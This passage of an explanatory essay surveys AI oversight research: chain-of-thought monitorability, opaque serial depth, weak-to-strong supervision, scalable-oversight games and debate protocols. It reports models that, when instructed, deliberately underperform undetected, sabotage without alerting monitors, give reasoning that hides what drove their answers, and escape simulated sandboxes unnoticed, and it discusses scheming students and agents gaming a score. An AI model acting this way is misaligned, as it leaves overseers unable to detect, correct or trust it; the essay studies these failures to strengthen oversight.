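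A related measure, controllability, is how often a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. A low score helps monitoring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, reporting tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Scores ranged from 0.1 to about 15.4 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

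Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring in tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks it can do without much written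 reasoning.

Much of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, and the gap with Sol narrowed when Astra wrote more, though it didn't close everywhere. In one test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra otherwise respected safety restrictions better than Sol. This matters for whether people should use Astra, but not for a control argument, which assumes a hostile model.

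Astra can also do more tasks without writing out steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra could solve problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. This weakens the argument from necessity, even though Astra is still a transformer that writes English.

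AISI had expected some decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) offers a partial explanation. Models reason better without text when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some of the paper's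 tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. OpenAI still expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

Monitors don't always do better when they can read the chain of thought. Exame reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the record of actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't published the number of cases or explained the result, so it may not mean much. But it contradicts the usual finding, including in OpenAI's own tests, that monitors do better with the reasoning than without it. A plausible justification in the chain of thought may have persuaded the monitor to overlook violations visible in the actions.

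### Designs that need less text

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once, picks a token and feeds that token back in. Two alternatives change different parts of this cycle.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs a block of its layers several times before it picks each token, feeding the block's output back in as its input. The model still writes text, but it does more hidden work between one token and the next.

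A latent-reasoning model, such as Meta's COCONUT, can reason without writing tokens. At the end of a pass, it feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input. It can repeat this many times before it writes an answer, and a monitor has no text to read for those steps.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a way to compare such designs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can perform without passing through something interpretable, such as written text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, add a rule for what counts as interpretable. Roughly, the model must produce tokens whose meanings it learned from human material in pretraining. Developers can work out the depth before they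 train the model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, length is the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take an invented model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of 131,072. The two logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160.

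| How the model reasons | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 tokens | 5,160 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens, running all its layers twice for each | about 10,300 |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps, then answers | about 5.2 million |

Writing more tokens barely changes the depth, because a monitor can read the partial result at every token. The looped version is as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers. The latent version is a thousand times deeper than the first version. Redwood Research estimates a depth of 17,000 or less for every open-weight model that reasons in text.

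The measure tracks how much a model could do without text, but not whether the text it writes is honest or clear. Heavy reinforcement learning could therefore make the text illegible without changing the depth.

### Whether these designs compete

Looping appears to have reached frontier models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that OpenAI had used it in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as a bigger model also would. Kahn's description of looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer is therefore too strong.

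Pachocki's reply is reassuring about the kind of system Astra is, but a factor of two may matter more than it seems. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis published just before the release, cites earlier experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers could do tasks about six times as long. The analysis describes this estimate as uncertain and adds that loops probably help less than new layers do. It also quotes Geoffrey Irving of AISI, who reports that experts on circuit complexity told him a limit on depth is not much use unless it is very low.

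It is also uncertain whether the limit holds in the way people assume. If a looped model lets early loops on one token use results that late loops stored for previous tokens, information can pass through the loops many times without becoming text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an informal test in which Astra, without written reasoning, solved chains of arithmetic about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The author says this proves nothing by itself. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater controllability, but that doesn't settle how much Astra can do without text.

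Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was more worried that a developer might next be able to increase the number of loops, with little or no retraining, as soon as competitors did. Published research gives some reason to doubt that this would be worthwhile. The Astra analysis includes a literature summary that an AI model wrote and the author had mostly not checked against the papers. According to that summary, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters (trained weights), averaged 32 loops in training. Of the later models, Ouro used four loops and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether this pattern holds at Astra's scale.

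There is much less evidence on long latent reasoning, and the very deep systems in Redwood's comparisons are hypothetical. But latent steps save the computation needed to write reasoning out, which gives developers a reason to use them. OpenAI has found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation to run.

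### Reading the machine from the inside

If models stop reasoning in readable text, overseers could try to read their internal states instead. Some researchers who study recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in, say these networks are no harder to interpret than today's language models and may be easier. A looped model runs the same block repeatedly, so it has fewer separate parts to understand.

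Huginn offers some evidence for this. Because it can stop after a varying number of loops, its intermediate states have to be close to something it could output. A commenter on the Astra analysis who had experimented with Huginn thought this could make a looped model easier to interpret than an ordinary model of the same depth, but harder than one with the same number of parameters. Huginn's developers also saw its internal states trace rotating shapes as it processed numbers, which suggests that at least some of its hidden computation has a regular structure.

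A regular structure is still far from a plan that a monitor can recognise. The same commenter considered Huginn's loops much worse for monitoring than a chain of thought, because each intermediate state yields only a single token rather than a connected argument. This evidence also all comes from one small model. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read internal states, but researchers might have to rebuild and revalidate such tools for every new architecture, whereas the English in a chain of thought stays the same across architectures.

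### What overseers can check without the reasoning

Some checks require only that an AI system, whatever its architecture, produce output in a form that people or their tools can examine. A bank can refuse an AI agent's payment above a certain limit without knowing why the agent is making it, and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Code is harder to check because it can pass every test and still contain a flaw, but people can at least run it. Even a debate transcript could exist when the model's private reasoning is unreadable, because the model writes the transcript for a judge.

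How much monitors can catch from actions alone depends on the harm. OpenAI concludes that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, the actions alone would be incriminating enough. In its test of sabotage in a copy of its own systems, monitors given Astra's actions did much better than monitors given only its chain of thought. A monitor given both, and tuned to catch as much as possible, missed almost nothing. In the standard tests, Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. In one of those tests, however, Astra's actions were easier to monitor only because it hid a forbidden data transfer less skilfully than Sol did.

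AISI's results are less comforting. 凤凰网 reports that in one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. Anyone making a control argument has to use the 45 per cent figure, because a hostile model wouldn't refuse. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

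Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case, because safety research that an AI makes mediocre on purpose may look the same as the work of an AI that isn't very good at it. Readable reasoning could sometimes reveal the difference. Without it, an overseer would need an independent estimate of how good the work should have been.

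## Weaker models as supervisors of stronger ones

People can't check everything an advanced AI system does, so developers have other models do much of the checking. In AI control, the checker is often a weaker model that developers trust. They can then assume the worst about the stronger model's motives. But they still have to assume that the weaker model has decent motives or is too limited to act on bad ones, so the scheme is motivation-agnostic only about the stronger model.

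### Why trust a weaker model

The best reason to trust a weaker model as a supervisor is its limited ability. A model that fails at long deceptions when researchers ask it to attempt them probably isn't carrying one out unasked, whatever its motivations. Researchers can also spend years testing an older model for hidden behaviour under many conditions. A long record of good conduct is some evidence too, but weaker than it seems, because it provides little information about how the model would behave if given its first chance to do serious damage.

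Unfortunately, a good checker also needs to be capable. GPT-6 Astra can do so much mathematics without writing any steps that its developers would struggle to argue that it can't plan in secret. If the best model they can trust because it can't plan in secret stays the same while new models keep improving, the checker will fall further behind the models it checks.

Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones has been easier under the current paradigm than it might have been under another. Developers have scaled up similar designs on similar human-made data, so most new models have a slightly less capable predecessor that uses words in much the same way. The older model can read the newer one's output directly, and the gap in capability has usually been small enough for its judgement to be of some use.

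Shared training data can weaken supervision, because a checker can't catch a mistake that it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. Language models used as judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41. The mistakes of leading models were also becoming more alike as the models improved.

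### Weak-to-strong generalization

A weaker model can also help to train a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. In nearly every case the larger model did better than its supervisor, even though it was trained to copy the supervisor's labels. They called this weak-to-strong generalization.

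To measure how much better, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score served as a ceiling, and they calculated

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling model 80. The student gained 15 of the 20 available points, or 75 per cent of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor recovers none of the gap, and one that does worse gets a negative figure. The calculation requires knowing the correct answers, so researchers can only do it on tasks where they don't really need a weak supervisor.

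The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student during training for keeping its own confident answers when the supervisor disagreed. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

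Students recovered less on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered more than 40 per cent when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but close to nothing with the weakest supervisors. They did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 per cent. This task was the most like real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

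Burns and colleagues also explained why their setup might make the method look better than it is. A system trained on human text will be very good at predicting what people say, so under human supervision it might learn to predict its supervisors' verdicts, errors included. The student models in their experiments had no comparable training in imitating small models. In one test, they made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's verdict into each question. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent and, with the confidence method, from around 80 per cent to about 5 per cent.

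Their student models had probably also seen many of the tasks during pretraining, with answers written by competent people. Even the models tested on chess puzzles had been pretrained on games between fairly strong players. Knowledge that no human has would not appear in pretraining data this way, and might be harder to elicit. The researchers added that nobody yet knows what superhuman models will look like.

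None of these students showed any sign of trying to hide what it knew, either. A scheming student could learn to reproduce the weak labels while hiding its better judgement, and its developers couldn't tell without correct answers to check against. Weak-to-strong training therefore depends on training having the effect developers hope for, so it isn't motivation-agnostic in the way that monitoring is.

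### What the student has to know already

Burns and colleagues think the weak supervisor's labels only have to pick out the right concept from those the student has already learned. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably already has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved a version of this for small networks. They represent a concept as a direction in a very high-dimensional space. Pretraining has already identified a much smaller region that contains the right direction, and the weak labels help the strong model find the direction within that region. If the region has *s* dimensions, the strong model needs roughly *s*^1.5 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A region of 100 dimensions would take on the order of 1,000 examples, however large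 the whole space was. The proof assumes that pretraining has found the right region and doesn't address how likely that is.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the student isn't pretrained. In its mathematical model, an untrained student starts in a random direction. In a million dimensions, that direction has a correlation of about 0.001 with the right one, and training makes no progress even on correct labels. Pretraining brings the student close enough to the right direction that training on noisy labels can take it most of the remaining way. In a simulation, students that started with a correlation of 0.1 never beat their supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or above soon did. However, the paper's theorem only covers concepts that are too hard to learn from scratch, so it partly assumes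 its conclusion.

They also tested real language models, using as students 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from successive stages of pretraining. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labelled which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest stages failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and the improvement eventually levelled off. They trained only a simple final layer on each student, so the students could use only what they had learned in pretraining. This design made some dependence on pretraining almost certain, but the results do show that the relevant concepts appear during pretraining.

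A student may be able to improve somewhat on its supervisor even without a head start. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a supervisor and a student of the same type, both doing linear regression. The student sees too few labelled examples to reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it can avoid some of the supervisor's errors simply because it copies imperfectly. This effect alone seems unlikely to produce a system that understands honesty much better than its supervisor does.

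Human text is the obvious source for a model to learn concepts like honesty. People constantly write about lying, promising, and doing what somebody meant rather than what they literally said. Training a model to predict this writing encourages it to represent those distinctions. Training an agent mainly by reinforcement learning might not, unless the distinctions helped it earn reward.

Even language models don't hold every concept in a form that developers can elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no labels and relies on concepts that are already salient to the model. To test its limits, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's answers matched that person's preference no more often than chance. A weak supervisor's labels could have taught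 the model this preference, because it is a simple rule. If the missing concept were as complicated as honesty, the supervisor would have to teach it through labels that were often wrong.

### Higher scores since 2025

Researchers have since recovered much more of the gap on some tasks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (covered in the newsletter Import AI, April 2026), used a model of half a billion parameters to supervise one of 4 billion on a task about chatbot preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent.

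The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. Another of their methods worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much worse there. When Wen and colleagues adapted a third method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to bring out what Sonnet knew, and they concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. Transferring a method to a new kind of AI would be a harder test than any of these.

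The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see how much of the gap each one recovered. On the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, which let them score well without using the supervisor. Developers supervising a superhuman system would have no such score to improve and could not easily notice this sort of trick.

Other studies found failures that an average can hide. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tried the confidence method on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with GPT-2 as supervisor, and recovered −10.76 per cent of the gap, which means the student ended up worse than GPT-2. A method that used the weak labels more selectively raised the figure to 14.92 per cent, still a poor result.

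A strong model holds many concepts, and training can bring out the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods on data that contained some conspicuous feature other than truth. All the methods performed worse because of it. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't fix the problem. Without correct answers to check against, developers might never find out that a model had learned the conspicuous feature instead of the truth.

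### Rating overseers against the systems they oversee

None of these experiments set the stronger model against its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did so in four games, in which an overseer tries to stop a usually stronger model from getting away with something. They borrowed the Elo system from chess, which turns a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

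chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(*gap* / 400))

Here *gap* is the evader's rating minus the overseer's. With equal ratings, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points below the evader has about a 9 per cent chance.

The researchers rated each model in each game twice, once as the overseer and once as the evader. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. As general ratings increased, they expected skill at a game to stay flat until models were good enough to play, then rise steadily, then level off once models had mastered the game. Developers can compare how steeply skill rises in each role to see which side benefits more from general ability.

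In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them, and greater capability helped the villagers more than the killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Greater capability helped the judge but not the debaters. In Backdoor Code, an evader hides a flaw in a program and an overseer inspects it, and greater capability helped the evader much more than the overseer. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome. Greater capability helped the monitor but not the escaping AI.

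Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. The chain fails if any step fails. They used their fitted ratings to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed against a model 400 points above the starting overseer in general ability. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. A judge guessing at random would be right in half of the debates, so the Debate figure is barely better than chance.

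These odds are poor, but they don't measure the chance of losing control of a real system. The evaders were following instructions to deceive, and the researchers tested single steps of oversight, then multiplied the results as though the steps were independent. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code only had to pass automated tests, and people would often have found them obvious. More capable evaders won that game more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the flaws better. In Wargames, the AI only had to describe an escape to a narrator, which is very different from carrying one out. The narrator had the AI try to manipulate the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12 per cent of the transcripts, which suggests the narrator was relying on stock plots.

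The general pattern is more useful than the percentages. Oversight works best when the overseer has an easier job than an equally able evader, and when extra ability helps the overseer more than the evader. Both conditions depend on the task, so developers could look for tasks and rules that favour the overseer.

### If ability jumps

A sudden jump would remove the intermediate models from the chain. The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to hypothetical cases. In each case, the strongest model is 800 points ahead of the trusted one, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

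| At equal general ability | One step of 800 points | Four steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer has a 400-point advantage | 9% | 33% |
| Neither side has an advantage | 1% | 0.3% |

In the first row, each small step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so all four succeed 33 per cent of the time. Going straight from the weakest model to the strongest would cut this to 9 per cent. In the second row, the intermediate models lower the chance of success, because each is another overseer that faces a stronger opponent without having an easier task. A gradual series therefore helps only when the overseer's task is easier than its opponent's.

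Burns and colleagues also found mixed results. On chess puzzles, students learned more when each model taught the next size up than when the smallest taught the largest directly. The same approach gave only small improvements on language benchmarks and none on the chatbot preference task. On that task, students far stronger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse as they learned the supervisors' mistakes, well before they had seen all the data once. A developer would need correct answers to know when best to stop training.

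Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, while Byrnes expects a jump. If a jump happened, developers could try to rebuild the series of models by training smaller versions of the new system. If those versions were less capable in the ways that matter, developers might soon be able to show that some were too limited to scheme. But they would not have years of study or a record of past behaviour, which take time to acquire however much money a laboratory has.

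### If the strong system is not a language model

If developers build something like Byrnes's brain-like AGI while today's language models are still available, a language model might have to supervise it, since Byrnes doubts that a weaker version of the AGI could be trusted to do so. Researchers would already know a lot about the language model, and it would understand human concepts that the AGI might not. If developers kept the language model's weights fixed, it would also stay the same while the AGI kept learning.

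The two systems might also make different mistakes, which would help. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models and found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. All of the models were language models, though, so the finding may not hold for models that differ much more from each other.

The closest thing to a test across different kinds of system comes from image recognition. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two versions of DINO, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time. One student reached 60.7 per cent, recovering 58 per cent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling. The other reached 64.2 per cent but recovered only 42 per cent of its gap, because its ceiling was higher. So a supervisor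 can improve a student that learned in a very different way.

This is encouraging, but teaching a network to tell dogs from lorries is easier than teaching it honesty. A network can learn to separate dogs from lorries without labels because they look different, whereas an honest plan and a dishonest one may look the same until somebody asks what the planner believed. A brain-like AGI could well learn what honesty is by observing people. But it would also learn to predict what its supervisor approves of, and those predictions might fit the supervisor's labels even better than honesty does. Burns and colleagues ran a test in which imitating the supervisor was trivial, and the result suggests that a student might gain little in that situation.

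Developers could partly check for this before relying on the method. Yao and colleagues found that weak supervision worked better when a simple classifier could read the concept from a model's internal states. On one harmlessness task, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation among the Pythia students. Researchers could look for honesty inside an unfamiliar system in the same way, using cases that people can judge. Finding it would show that the system could represent honesty, but not that training had made it honest.

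Using a language model only as a monitor requires less, because the new system doesn't have to share the language model's concepts. But the new system must act slowly enough for the monitor to step in, and through outputs the monitor can examine and understand. A language model would be as unable as a person to evaluate the company strategy in Byrnes's example, unless it could redo much of the work behind the strategy.

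Developers would also need new evidence that the pairing worked. Engels and colleagues fitted their ratings to games between language models, and a system with a different mix of abilities might be far better at evading a monitor than its general rating suggested. Someone would have to test the new system against the monitor on tasks where people know which actions are harmful, while the system was still weak enough to test safely.

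## Debate: training models to expose each other's errors

A weak supervisor has an easier job if another model finds the mistakes. In debate, a second, equally capable model earns reward for finding flaws in the first model's answer and explaining them to a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided.

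Two models, called Alice and Bob in most papers, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The models train by self-play, playing against copies of themselves to improve, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, developers can ask a model for an answer without holding a debate, since a model trained to win should have learned to open with answers that survive a challenge.

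Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only the point about passports, instead of comparing beaches, weather and everything else. A debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both sides play well, the winner probably had the better case overall, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

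Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

### Finding one false entry among 1,000

Suppose a ledger has 1,000 entries that add up to £50,000, and Alice claims the total is £50,100. The judge has no time to add up the entries. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to state subtotals for the first 500 entries and the last 500. She gives £25,000 and £25,100, and the judge checks only that these add up to £50,100. Since the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. Bob has done the addition, so he knows the second one is wrong.

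Alice then has to split those 500 entries into two groups of 250. The disputed group roughly halves each round, so after ten rounds only one of the original 1,000 entries is left. Alice claims that this entry is £150, but the judge looks it up and sees £50.

The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. A million entries would take only about twenty rounds. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have ended at a correct entry whichever subtotals he challenged, and he would have lost. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count the prime numbers below some limit.

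The method works here because the judge can look at the ledger, so nobody can lie about the last entry, and because Bob can tell which half contains the error.

### The complexity theorem

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that solving them takes. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If a model proposes an answer and H only has to check it, the pair can solve the larger class NP. With an opponent, Alice's statement *x* has to survive every possible reply *y* to the question *q*:

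there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins from a given Go position when the length of the game is limited.

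The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the questions have exact answers. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as analogies and did not expect real machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. Unlimited computing power turned out to be the most important assumption, because it guarantees that Bob can find any flaw that exists.

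### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a problem with this assumption in 2020, when they tested debate with people in all the roles. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly show that she is wrong with a standard test, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so he has to guess. If he knew as little about the ledger, he would have to guess right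 ten times in a row, which would happen in about one in 1,000 debates.

Changing who wins when Bob gets stuck doesn't solve the problem. If Bob loses, Alice can lie and win by being obscure, but if Alice loses, Bob can defeat any long, truthful argument by insisting it has a flaw somewhere.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps a person could check. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the simplest version, an honest debater can win with little more work than the argument itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant, however long the argument is.

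This works only if Alice can produce a version of the argument that people could check line by line, and if both debaters can predict how people would judge each step. The protocol also relies on cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. This makes lying harder because the copies have to give consistent answers.

Human judges are not perfectly consistent, so another version uses probabilities. In one example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and states a 75 per cent chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75 per cent.

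This version requires that small errors don't build up over a long argument. If the probabilities for individual judgements change by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion must change by at most K × δ, for some fixed number K. The judge's workload grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps (100 for a 10,000-step argument). Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million human judgements for one disputed step. Those constants are convenient for the proof, and a practical version would need far smaller ones.

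A greater limitation is that Alice has to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long to produce, even if the model's own version is short. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works. Debaters could avoid this by expanding only the disputed part of the argument, as in the ledger, but that brings back the problem of obfuscation.

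### Letting Bob be unsure

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues keep the ledger's method of splitting claims but change Bob's job. Alice divides the question into subclaims, and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

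Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she uses the same tactic in the next round, his error falls to at most 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win.

The protocol is harder for an honest Alice, who can be sure of winning only if she knows the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up and her argument is stable. Stability is measured by a number, ρ. If each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse that majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument with 100 parallel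 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100, so a 1 per cent doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

If Alice can't find a stable way to divide up a claim, she loses even if the claim is true. The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments in exchange for protecting people from false ones.

The theorem also shows that for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob can limit her winnings without using vastly more computation. But the allowed increase includes a factor that grows as *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 128 with two subclaims and about 10.7 billion with ten, so arguments have to split into only a few subclaims per round. Deeper arguments also reduce the payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice, which is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. In the ledger, ρ is 2 because both halves must be right,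 so ten levels give 1/2^11, or 1/2,048, and training would have to respond to a difference that small.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Which motives the theorems ignore

None of these theorems assumes that the debaters value honesty. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater can beat an opponent with any aims. But one debater must still argue the honest side and try to win. If Alice is hostile, protection depends on Bob, who in practice is usually a copy of Alice.

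In a zero-sum game, the two sides gain nothing by cooperating if each wants only its own reward. But copies of a model that cared about something outside the game might both prefer to let a harmful answer through, and the theorems don't cover that case. Having a single model prove its answers to the judge would avoid relying on competition. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops such protocols for computations that consult an outside source of judgement.

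Debate is therefore motivation-agnostic in a weaker sense than a sandbox, which works without changing the model. With debate, it doesn't matter what a model wanted before training, as long as training makes it play close to optimally and keeps it playing that way.

### What a safety case would have to show

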